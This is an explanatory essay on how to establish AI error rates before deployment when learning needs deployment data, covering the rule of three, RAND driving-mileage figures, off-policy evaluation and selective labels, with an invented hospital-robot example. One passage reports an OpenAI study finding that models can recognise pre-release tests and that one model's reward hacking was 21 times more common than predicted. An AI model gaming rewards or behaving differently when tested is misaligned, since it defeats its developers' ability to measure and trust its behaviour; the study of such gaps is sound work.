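# Verifying AI error rates before real-world testing when the training data must come from deployment

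## Why testing and learning can each wait on the other

Some AI systems learn from data that exist only once the systems are in use. A driverless car learns from the traffic around it, and a hospital model that recommends treatments learns from what then happens to the patients. Regulators and the public want to know how often such a system makes harmful mistakes before anybody lets it loose, but the mistakes that matter are the ones it makes in use. This produces a circle:

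1. The system needs data from use to become good enough.
2. Permission for use depends on a known error rate.
3. People can measure the error rate under real conditions only by putting the system to use.

The need for data from use is easiest to see in driverless cars. *Mutual Benefit* (2024), a paper in favour of sharing such data with the public, describes much of what these cars now do on public roads as data collection for the algorithms of later cars. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote in a post of 8 January 2026, reproduced in Pplware's *Elon Musk afirma*, that safe driving without supervision needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data. His earlier figure of about 6 billion miles was an estimate of what worldwide regulatory approval would take. These are a developer's guesses, and reaching a mileage total does not by itself show that the cars are ready to drive unsupervised.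 Tesla's cars have since passed 10 billion miles with drivers watching over them, according to the company's safety page, as relayed by Agent009 in *Tesla Logs 10 Billion Miles Using Full Service Driving*. Yet Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, reported on 21 October that Tesla now aims to bring unsupervised driving to customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, and only in the areas where its robotaxis run.

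Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) write in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* that much uncertainty surrounds the safety of autonomous vehicles "until demonstrated by operation itself". Older kinds of engineering mostly avoid this problem. According to Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, they rest on the premise that the first unit in the field is already safe enough for mass production and, apart from recalls, won't have to be changed afterwards. Koopman and Wagner doubt that practicable tests can support such a claim for a system that relies on machine learning. A system may also be safe enough before anyone can know that it is, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) rates showing that a system is safe before routine operation begins as harder than making it safe.

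How much testing and learning wait on each other depends on where the system will operate. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini contrast a car for millions of ordinary buyers, which has to cope with any public road, with a self-driving metro train or a factory crane, whose task is narrow and well understood. A hospital corridor falls somewhere between these.

### The delivery robots, and some definitions

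Suppose, as an invented example, that a hospital wants robots to carry medicines and samples between wards. Together, the robots would make 200 trips a day and learn from them when the lifts fill up, how visitors wander, and what a porter pushing a bed does when a robot is in the way. The hospital will accept at most one harmful error in 10,000 trips, where a harmful error means that a robot hits a person or leaves a medicine on the wrong ward. A fleet exactly at this limit would make one harmful error every 50 days on average, or about seven a year.

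Each trip is a *trial*, one occasion on which the system can go wrong. A trial might also be a mile of driving or one diagnosis by a diagnostic model. The *error rate* is the probability that the system makes a defined error on one trial under stated conditions. In the usual simple model, trials are independent and have the same error probability, like tosses of a biased coin. Successive trips are not really independent, but Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini consider the model a tolerable approximation when mishaps are rare.

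Both "defined error" and "stated conditions" are important in that definition. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reported that Tesla's AI chief spoke in July 2026 of more than 380,000 such miles with "zero notable incidents". That count becomes an error rate only once someone has defined which incidents are notable, preferably before the driving starts. Safety engineers would like to count potential accidents, such as a vehicle leaving its safe envelope, because there are more of them to learn from. But Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini point out that the logs may reliably record only the serious accidents.

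The conditions come in through the *operating conditions*, the mix of situations that the system meets in actual use, as opposed to the mix in its training or test data. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write the error rate as a sum over all possible inputs $x$:

$$\text{error rate} = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\{N(x) \neq f(x)\}\, O(x)$$

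Here $N(x)$ is what the system does, $f(x)$ is what it should do, the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the two differ and 0 otherwise, and $O(x)$ is the probability that $x$ comes up in use. The error rate depends on $O$, so it can change even when the system does not.

Say a robot makes a harmful error once in 100,000 trips through quiet corridors and once in 1,000 trips through crowded ones. If 1% of trips are crowded, its overall error rate is about 1 in 50,000, well within the target. If 20% are crowded, the rate is about 1 in 4,800, which misses the target by a factor of two. This is why *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) calls miles on empty roads "low value". Moving from one site to another also changes the overall rate, because the mix of conditions changes. In a worked example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 14% of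 the scenarios a vehicle encounters in one domain are adverse, compared with 9% in another.

A *confidence bound* is an upper limit on the error rate that a tester calculates from test results, using a method that is wrong at most a stated share of the time, such as 5%. Testers need it because dividing errors by trials gives zero after a test with no errors, and the true rate is almost certainly higher. *Retraining* means any update of the system from new data.

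### Frozen, versioned and continuous learning

An error rate describes one particular system, so it matters whether that system changes. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026) at the US Food and Drug Administration distinguish three kinds of model in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*. A frozen model ("locked") always gives the same result for the same input, and use does not change it. A versioned model ("adaptive") learns in separate steps, so it can be tested between versions. A continuously learning model updates itself with each new case or task.

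Freezing the model gives testers a fixed system to measure, but Burgon and colleagues note that frozen models can get worse over time as clinical settings change. The hospital's robots would also stop learning about the hospital. Updating the model in periodic versions is a compromise, but the error rate is uncertain again with each new version.

A system that learns continuously is never finished, so there is no final version to test. Its designers can, however, fix beforehand the rule by which it changes. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) describes the MiWaves pilot study, a digital-health trial whose designers chose a simple statistical model with exact update formulas so that learning would stay stable without anyone adjusting it mid-trial. Designers still can't tell from such a rule what the system will have learned by the third month.

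Approval procedures were developed for systems that stay fixed after deployment. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) identifies this as a problem, under both American and European regulation, for medical agents that keep changing. Engineers have tended to start from fixed systems too. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) reports a study by specialists from Airbus, Renault, Thales and other firms on how to certify machine learning. It covers only systems that finish learning before they enter service and whose training data do not depend on their own decisions. The paper describes this limit as a reasonable first step, but it excludes the systems most affected by the circular dependence between testing and learning.

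### What a laboratory test set leaves open

Developers can test the robots thoroughly in a laboratory, on a large set of cases kept apart from the training data. This is worth doing and catches many errors, but it does not give the error rate in use, partly because the situations differ. The ward has spilled drinks, parked beds and shift changes, whereas the laboratory has dry floors and volunteers who know they are in a test. Delseny and colleagues expect performance in operation to be "probably very different" from performance on the test data.

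The same gap has been measured in chatbots. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) find that most pre-release tests are a poor guide to how often a model will misbehave in use, because they cover too few situations, their prompts are unrepresentative, and models can often recognise them as tests. The researchers instead took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. Even so, one misbehaviour of GPT-5.4, a form of reward hacking (collecting reward in training without doing what the developers wanted), was 21 times as common as predicted, at 35.2 cases per 100,000 against 1.7. The main cause seems to have been that the test environment did not reproduce the real one faithfully enough. Users' requests had also shifted, but that mattered less. Better engineering could therefore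 fix some of the error, but the developers learned its size only after release.

A test set also stays fixed while the system's own actions change the situations it later faces. Suppose the robots always stop when someone steps in front of them. After a month, the nurses have learned this and cut in much closer, leaving gaps shorter than any in the test. In medicine, acting on a model's output can also make the records misleading. If a model warns that a patient will deteriorate and doctors treat her in time to prevent it, the warning looks like a false alarm in the log.

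The size of this effect has to be determined case by case. Williams and colleagues concede that replaying a single reply may miss how users and the model adapt to each other, but in preliminary experiments, longer simulated exchanges did not meaningfully improve their predictions. More adaptation is likely where people share a corridor with a machine for months.

Learning from one's own actions is also risky, because exploring means sometimes trying something other than what currently looks best. *Absolutist AI* (2023) argues that some of those acts would be disastrous even once, and that developers have less control over what a system learns after deployment. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had already raised both concerns, listing "safe exploration" and "distributional shift", the change of situations between training and use, among five practical research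 problems.

Some harmful cases are too rare to appear in the data at all. A million driven miles contain only a few safety-critical events, according to *An Accelerated Approach to Safely and Efficiently Test Pre-Production Autonomous Vehicles* (2018). If the hospital's supplier runs 1,000 laboratory trips, a robot ten times worse than the target still has a 37% chance of finishing them without a harmful error. A clean record would be convincing only after tens of thousands of trips. Cases missing from the test data are probably missing from the training data too, so the robot has had no chance to learn them.

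The supplier can of course stage rare events, for instance by having an actor fall in front of a robot. That shows what the robot does when a patient falls. It says nothing about how often patients fall, and somebody has to think of the event first. Williams and colleagues checked how well hard cases predict frequency, using prompts that had provoked misbehaviour before. Where a misbehaviour became at least one and a half times more or less common in the next model, results on those prompts gave the right direction 54% of the time, which is hardly better than a coin. (They still regard such tests as crucial for finding out how a model behaves under stress.)

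### How low, and how sure

People who ask whether the robots are safe enough are usually asking two things at once: how low the error rate must be, and how sure one must be that it is that low. Bensalem and colleagues write the kind of guarantee they are after in a form that keeps the two apart:

$$P(\text{error rate} \le \varepsilon) > 1 - \delta$$

The number $\varepsilon$ says how low, and $\delta$ says how much doubt remains.

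The acceptable error rate depends on a judgement about how harmful the errors are. Civil aviation standards limit the probability of a catastrophic failure to $10^{-9}$ per flight hour and allow milder failures more often. Seven harmful errors a year might be tolerable in the hospital if they cause bruised shins, but not if they are overdoses.

How sure is a judgement about evidence, and it can swamp the other number. Strigini (2025), in slides for a workshop on dependable computing, takes a system whose assessors are 90% sure that it fails once in ten million missions. If the remaining 10% covers the possibility that it fails once in a hundred, the probability of a mishap on the next mission is

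$$0.9 \times 10^{-7} + 0.1 \times 10^{-2} \approx 10^{-3}$$

or one in a thousand, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt. Now let the robots' supplier be 90% sure of one harmful error in 100,000 trips, with the same bad alternative. The hospital should again reckon with about one in 1,000, ten times its target. Improving the claim to one in a million would change almost nothing. Cutting the doubt from 10% to 1% would bring the figure to about 1 in 9,100, close to the target.

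Strigini's 90% is a degree of belief, whereas the 95% attached to a confidence bound is how often the method gives a correct ceiling. Treating confidence in a claim as a quantity in its own right goes back at least to Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), who argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that it is rarely possible to be certain of a claim about safety. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how wrong an assessment made before operation can be. Even so, public discussion tends to leave out how confident anyone is in a safety claim. People may accept that "safe" means a low probability of accidents, as Strigini (2023) observed in an earlier talk, but they are uneasy about being uncertain of that probability.

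Several kinds of evidence could reduce the doubt, listed here in order of increasing contact with the world. Recorded-data evaluation uses logs from a time when people or another system made the decisions, and a silent trial runs the new system on live inputs while nobody acts on its outputs. Simulation lets the system act in an artificial world, and supervised tests let it act in the real one while a person watches and can step in. Staged operation begins on a small scale and expands only as the record of safe operation grows. Retraining can weaken any of this evidence, and the law sets its own requirements for how much of it a developer must show.

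## How much error-free operation a claim about rare errors needs

How high the error rate could still be after a test without a single error depends on the length of the test. Call the robots' error rate $p$. One trip goes well with probability $1-p$, so $n$ independent trips all go well with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% confidence bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

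$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$, and so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A system with a higher error rate than this would have had less than a 5% chance of completing the test without an error. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and drug regulators rely on it when a suspected side effect has not appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. If 300 patients take a drug and none has a seizure, the risk of a seizure could still be as high as 1 in 100. For other confidence levels, only the 3 in the numerator changes, to 4.6 for 99% and 0.7 for 50%.

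The hospital wants at most one harmful error in 10,000 trips. Setting $3/n$ equal to 1/10,000 gives 30,000 clean trips, which take 150 days at 200 trips a day. If one harmful error happens, the test can continue, but it needs about 47,000 trips in all, or 237 days.

Robots that only just meet the target have a 95% chance of making at least one harmful error in 30,000 trips and so failing the 150-day test. Robots twice as good as the target would pass 22% of the time, and robots ten times as good would pass 74% of the time. The supplier therefore needs a fleet far better than the target to have a decent chance of proving that it meets the target.

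### What retraining does to the count

Now suppose the supplier retrains the robots every 30 days on data from the hospital. Each version makes 6,000 trips before the next one replaces it. If none of those trips has a harmful error, the bound is 3/6,000, or one error in 2,000 trips, which is five times the hospital's limit. The count then restarts at zero for the next version. Even if the hospital ran its robots for ten years without a harmful error, no version's own record would support a claim better than one error in 2,000 trips.

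Combining the records of all twelve versions gives a bound only on their average error rate, but the hospital needs to know the error rate of the version it is using now. The twelve versions made 72,000 trips without a harmful error, which gives a bound of 3/72,000, or one error in 24,000 trips. If eleven versions were perfect and the twelfth made a harmful error once in 2,000 trips, there would still be a 5% chance of 72,000 clean trips.

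Discarding the older trips seems wrong too. In *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, Strigini calls it "crazy" to treat an upgraded car as having no experience, and then asks how much its earlier driving proves. The answer depends on what one knows about the upgrade. A bigger fleet making 1,000 trips a day would avoid the question by completing 30,000 trips in 30 days, but the hospital would get its result for each version only on the day the supplier replaced it.

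### The RAND mileage figures

The best-known figures on driverless cars come from the same arithmetic. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, took human drivers in the United States in 2013 as their benchmark. Per 100 million miles, there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes. Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to drive

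1. without failure, to show that their failure rate is below some benchmark;
2. to estimate their failure rate to a given precision;
3. to show that their failure rate is lower than that of human drivers.

The table gives their answers at 95% confidence. The times in brackets are for 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
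|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Failure rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Failure rate below the human one, if it is in fact 20% lower | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

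The 275 million miles are simply 3 divided by the death rate per mile. Estimating the rate takes much longer because precision depends on how many deaths there are to count. For a margin of 20% at 95% confidence, the number is

$$\left(\frac{1.96}{0.2}\right)^2 \approx 96$$

and at the human rate 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. Nobody could run that as a test before release, whatever the size of the fleet, since 96 people would have died by the end of it.

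Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes even more miles. A test of 11 billion miles has an 80% chance of detecting that the cars are 20% safer, and a test of 5 billion miles has a 50% chance. If the cars are only 5% safer, the requirement rises to 215 billion miles, which Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous".

Injuries and ordinary crashes are more common than deaths, so they need proportionally fewer miles. Reported injuries were about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury are as strong evidence about injuries as 275 million miles without a death are about deaths. The equivalent figure for crashes is 1.6 million miles, but cars exactly as good as human drivers would have about three reported crashes over that distance. Google's cars had been in 11 crashes, most of them minor, over some 1.3 million miles by 2015. The 51 million and 65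 million miles in the table are therefore more realistic for crashes.

When RAND published the report, Paddock said that even 10 million miles would not be enough to draw statistical conclusions about safety, according to *Autonomous vehicles cannot be test-driven enough miles to demonstrate their safety* (2016). This is clearly right for deaths, because 10 million miles without a death give an upper bound of 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate.

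These totals depend on statistical choices unrelated to the cars. At 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, the 275 million miles fall to about 64 million. Kalra and Paddock also treat the human death rate as known and fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. Allowing for uncertainty in that rate would increase the miles needed. Tesla's 10 billion miles would be enough for much of the table, but they reflect the combined performance of the cars and the people supervising them.

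### Older results from aircraft and software

Strigini points out that none of this was new in 2016. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, had done a similar calculation at NASA for software on which lives depend, such as aircraft controls. They assumed a permitted failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a system fails on average once in about $10^{10}$ hours, so a tester with one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. Running ten thousand copies in parallel would cut the wait to 114 years, but such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

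Software engineers had hoped to shorten the wait by correcting each fault as it appeared, fitting a curve to the falling failure rate, and extrapolating. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose probability of failure per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six corrections. The extrapolated curve reached the required level after 23 corrections, but the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. The robots' supplier would have the same difficulty extrapolating from a series of improving versions, since each improvement leaves fewer errors from which to estimate the next.

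They did find one case in which enough testing is practical. If a system receives an input only once a month and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough. But someone still has to judge whether each answer was right, which can take much longer than producing it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that cheaper computers had since made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the test equipment and the judging of results can be trusted.

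The paper they were looking back on contains a more intuitive way to read a clean record. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask how long a program that has run for a time $t_0$ without failure will go on doing so. They treat the failure rate $\lambda$ as unknown and, to represent an observer with almost no prior knowledge, give every possible value of it equal weight. After the clean period, the observer's belief about $\lambda$ has the density $t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}$. A program with failure rate $\lambda$ survives a further time $t$ with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$, and averaging over the belief gives

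$$P(\text{no failure for a further } t) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

For $t = t_0$ this is one half. After 150 clean days, a hospital that knew nothing else about its robots should put the probability of a harmful error in the next 150 days at 50%. The probability of no harmful error over the next year would be 29%. It would be much higher over a short period, at 91% for the next 15 days.

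A real hospital would know something about its robots beforehand, and Littlewood and Strigini concede that their ignorant observer is rather unrealistic. So they also worked out how much prior knowledge would make up for a short test. In their example, the requirement is an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the test lasts a thousand hours. One observer who would just reach the required confidence after the test already put the chance of surviving a million hours at 46% beforehand, so the test added only four percentage points.

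Testing is still useful despite this requirement, which doesn't set a universal limit on the level of safety people can prove. Other authors have credited Littlewood and Strigini with such a limit, often a failure probability of $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$, but Littlewood and Strigini reject that reading and say the limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it. Prior evidence can also reduce the mileage needed, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* reworks the RAND questions on that basis with conservative Bayesian inference. This method draws the most pessimistic conclusion that a few stated prior beliefs allow, but somebody has to justify those beliefs.

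### Where the assumptions can fail

The rule of three assumes independent trials. Suppose that a hospital renumbers its lifts and every robot then delivers to the wrong ward until someone notices. Errors of this sort come in clusters, and long clean stretches between clusters are weaker evidence than they seem. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with one extra number, the probability $r$ that an error directly follows another error. When errors are rare, the confidence bound in this model becomes roughly

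$$p \approx \frac{3}{(1-r)\,n}$$

If $r$ is 0.9, errors come in runs of ten on average, and the hospital needs 300,000 clean trips instead of 30,000. If $r$ is 1, every trip has the same outcome as the first, so a clean test of any length provides no more evidence than a single clean trip.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, a companion paper from 2022, finds that in practice assuming independence sometimes makes almost no difference and sometimes makes a difference far too large to ignore. It also reports that a record with some failures can justify more confidence than a clean one. This can happen because an isolated error among successes is evidence that errors don't always cluster, and a clean record provides no such evidence.

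The conditions must also stay the same. The robots described earlier meet the target when 1% of their trips go through crowded corridors and miss it when 20% do. If the 150-day test falls in a calm season, when 1% of trips are crowded, they have a 55% chance of passing, and they could still miss the target the following winter. Littlewood and Strigini require test cases that are statistically representative of use. They add that nobody at the time knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

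Retraining violates the assumption that the system stays the same, and so does a correction meant to improve safety. Most models of the time assumed that corrections work. Littlewood and Strigini objected that a bad correction can do unlimited harm, and that the only way to gain confidence in one seems to be to run the software for a long time without the correction causing a failure. With continuous learning, each trip tests a slightly different robot, so even a perfect record bounds only the average error rate across versions that no longer exist.

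Finally, a claim about rare errors depends on people noticing and reporting them. A nurse who finds another ward's medicine may carry it over and tell no one. If staff report only half of the harmful errors, 30,000 trips without a report support a claim of one in 5,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before interpreting a count of zero. Under-reporting can distort the benchmark too. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that would raise the human crash rate from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet that logs every minor collision would look unfairly bad compared with the lower figure.

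### Near misses as a substitute for harm

If harm is rare, testers could count more common events instead, such as a robot stopping a few inches from a visitor. Traffic engineers have counted near misses and sudden braking for decades.

Some data support this approach. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking, recorded by cars connected to Google's Android Auto, with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 100,000 stretches of road in California and 65,000 in Virginia. Stretches with hard braking outnumbered those with reported crashes by 18 to 1. Stretches where drivers braked hard more often also had more crashes, even after the researchers adjusted for road type, number of lanes and the presence of ramps.

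Crashes rose much more steeply with hard braking in Virginia, where the coefficient was 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02. A conversion from braking to crashes that fitted one state would therefore be badly wrong in the other. Li and colleagues suggest that differences in traffic, roads and driving habits may explain the gap. Their study also compares places, where most of the drivers were human, so it doesn't show that a driverless car that brakes hard half as often as another is safer. That car may be braking too late.

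*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) similarly concludes that near-miss measures are reliable for ranking situations by severity but not for quantifying risk. One such measure is time to collision, the number of seconds before two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course. Many encounters with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds end safely.

The hospital must therefore also measure how often near misses lead to harm, which brings back the original problem. Leaving aside wrong deliveries, suppose one near miss in 50 ends with a robot hitting someone. A fleet at the hospital's limit would then have a near miss every 200 trips, or about 30 for each monthly version, which is enough to notice if a new version has twice as many. But to know the "one in 50" to within 20%, the hospital would have to record about 96 actual collisions, by the same formula as for the cars. At the permitted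 error rate, that would take 960,000 trips, or 13 years.

The supplier could use the ratio from other hospitals, but it would have to show that visitors and robots behave the same way there as in this one. Retraining can also change the ratio. For example, a version that passes closer to people but stops more dependably would have more near misses and fewer collisions.

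## Evidence from recorded data and silent trials

Before the new robots carry anything, the supplier can evaluate their software on old logs and run a silent trial on live inputs. The new system can't hurt anyone in either case, so records of 30,000 trips or more are much easier to get, although somebody else was making the decisions on those trips.

### Reweighting old decisions

Suppose an older version of the robots already works in another hospital. When one of them finds a corridor blocked, it either waits or takes a detour through the service lift. The old software picks the detour at random in 10% of cases, because the supplier wanted to learn about both options. The log contains 10,000 cases of a blocked corridor. The new software will always take the detour, and the hospital wants to know how often a detour ends in a harmful error.

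Recorded-data evaluation answers this in four steps. (Researchers in reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards, call it off-policy evaluation, a *policy* being a rule for choosing actions.)

1. For each logged case, take the situation $s$, the action $a$ and the outcome.
2. Find the probability with which the old policy took that action in that situation.
3. Find the probability with which the new policy would take it.
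4. Divide the new probability by the old one, multiply the outcome by the result, and average over all cases.

The ratio in step 4 is the *importance weight*:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

A logged detour has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, and a logged wait has a weight of 0/0.9 = 0. The 9,000 waits therefore add nothing to the estimate, and each of the 1,000 detours counts ten times. If two detours ended in a harmful error, the estimated error rate is 2 × 10/10,000, or 1 in 500. If none did, the rule of three applies to 1,000 cases, not 10,000, so the rate could still be as high as 1 in 333. To support a claim of one error in 10,000 detours, the supplier would need 30,000 detours without a harmful error, which would take a log of 300,000 blocked corridors.

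If the old software never took the detour, every weight is zero and there is no valid estimate. An assessor who averages errors could easily miss this, because the resulting error rate of zero looks like a perfect record. Averaging successes is safer, since the missing cases then lower the estimated success rate.

The probabilities in step 2 also have to be right for each situation. If the old software took detours mostly when the lift was empty, the logged detours were the easy ones, and a flat weight of 10 would make the new policy look too good. Porters don't record probabilities, so an analyst who uses their decisions has to estimate how likely each one was. That estimate will be biased if a porter reacted to something that isn't in the log, such as the sound of a trolley round the corner.

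Long sequences of decisions are much harder, because the weights multiply. Suppose a trip involves 20 choices between two options, the old software chose at random with equal probability, and the new software always makes the same choice in a given situation. Only about one logged trip in a million then matches all of the new software's choices, and its weight is about a million. At 200 trips a day, the hospital would record such a trip about once every 14 years.

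### A guaranteed minimum from old data

Ordinary confidence bounds work poorly with weights this large. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, showed this on a simplified version of Mountain Car, a standard toy task in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley. They scored each run between 0 and 1 and weighted 100,000 runs of an old policy to evaluate a new one. The weighted scores averaged 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible was about 2.5 billion. A textbook inequality that depends on the largest possible value gave a 95% lower bound of about −5.8 million for a score that cannot be negative.

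Their solution was to cap the weighted scores at some value $c$. Cutting off large values can only reduce the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. With a single cap for all $n$ runs, their bound becomes

$$\text{average score} \ge \bar{Y} - \sqrt{\frac{2 s^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7c \ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ and $s^2$ are the mean and variance of the capped scores, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong. A low cap shrinks the last term but also lowers $\bar{Y}$. The method uses a twentieth of the data to choose the cap and computes the bound from the rest. For Mountain Car, the best cap was around 100 and the bound was 0.154, compared with 0.055 for the best of the older inequalities tested.

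The formula is less useful for rare errors. Suppose all 1,000 logged detours went well, and each success is scored as 1. With a cap of 10, the formula shows with 95% confidence that at least 91% of detours go well, whereas counting the 1,000 detours directly gives 99.7%. The formula's bound is lower because it has to hold for any pattern of weights and treats the number of logged detours as random.

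Thomas and colleagues designed it for cases like advertising, where the outcome of interest is fairly common. Their second experiment used a simulator that Adobe had built from a large company's website data. Users clicked an average of 0.0765 times over 20 adverts under the old policy for choosing adverts and 0.086 times under the new one, a 12% improvement. With data from two million simulated users of the old policy, the 95% lower confidence bound on the new policy's average was 0.077, just enough to show that it was better. With five million, the bound rose to 0.0803. Roughly one user in 13 clicked under the old policy, and the hospital's harmful errors are supposed to be hundreds of times rarer.

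A companion paper, *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), turns the bound into a rule for releasing new policies. Its algorithm uses a fifth of the log to search for one promising candidate and the other four fifths to test it. If the candidate's lower bound is at least as high as a chosen baseline, such as the current policy's estimated performance, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found" and the current policy stays. The algorithm uses each batch of test data only once, because testing two candidates on the same data can double the chance of passing a bad one. Repeating the procedure at every update also adds to the risk, which can reach $k\delta$ after $k$ rounds according to *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017).

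On Mountain Car, the version that uses the capped bound never changed the policy with 50 runs of data. It found improvements with 900 runs, or with 400 when the search was restricted to policies fairly close to the old one. A version that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, a common method in medical statistics, needed only about 50 runs, but its guarantee is approximate. The algorithms wrongly passed a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases on Mountain Car and never in the other two tasks, although the setting allowed 5%.

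The experiments also show why developers want data from deployment. With 200 runs collected all at once under the old policy, two of the approximate versions reached an average score of about 0.6. When the algorithm could switch to a better policy as soon as one passed and use it to collect more runs, the average was between 0.7 and 0.86.

In these papers, "safe" means that a policy's average score is probably no worse than the baseline's. A robot that delivers faster but hits slightly more people could count as safe, depending on how the supplier scores collisions. The guarantee also assumes that the environment stays the same, and Thomas and colleagues warn that the guarantee is only approximate if the environment changes.

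### Outcomes that the old decisions hid

In the corridor example, the supplier knows how every logged choice turned out, but many logs are missing some outcomes. A court, for instance, learns whether a defendant will come back for trial only if the judge releases him. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, use bail as their main example of data in which earlier human decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the same problem arises wherever a decision screens people in or out. It is a particular problem for anyone who wants to replace the people deciding, because, as D’Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the evaluation data come from the system that the new one is meant to improve on.

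Lakkaraju and colleagues found a partial solution that relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose one judge releases 90% of defendants and another, with similar cases, releases 70%. An analyst can take the defendants the lenient judge released and have the model jail the riskiest of them until only 70% of that judge's defendants remain free. Everyone the model still releases has a known outcome, so the analyst can compare the model's failures with the strict judge's. But analysts can't use this method to check a model that would release people whom even the most lenient judge kept in jail.

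*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) shows how missing outcomes can make a model learn the reverse of the truth. The model predicts acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, from an electrocardiogram (ECG). Only an invasive test confirms the diagnosis, and doctors order it for only some patients. Some forms of the disease hardly show on an ECG, so doctors test patients with those forms because of other signs, such as their symptoms.

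In an invented example, 1,000 patients have normal-looking ECGs, and 50 of them have a form of the disease that the ECG can't show. Doctors test 45 of these 50, because they look ill, and 95 of the other 950. The hidden disease is then present in 32% of the 140 tested patients and 0.6% of the untested ones. If it is equally common overall among patients with alarming ECGs, and doctors test nearly all of them, about 5% of those tested have it. Among tested patients, the hidden disease is therefore about six times as common in those with normal ECGs as in those with alarming ones. If this difference outweighs the disease that the ECG does show, a model trained only on tested patients will rank those with normal ECGs as higher risk.

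Schubert and colleagues then looked for the effect in real records. They trained three ECG models on patients who had had the invasive test, to predict whether doctors would go on to open or bypass an artery. They measured performance by AUROC (or AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.740 and 0.770 on tested patients. When used to predict a major cardiac event within 30 days in untested patients, they scored between 0.381 and 0.478, which is worse than chance.

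The two results use different outcomes because nobody knows the state of an untested patient's arteries. A cardiac event can have other causes, so some drop was to be expected. But models trained on forms of the disease that show on an ECG still scored between 0.680 and 0.709, while a model trained on unstable angina, which often doesn't show, scored 0.310. This suggests that the change of outcome was not the main cause of the reversal.

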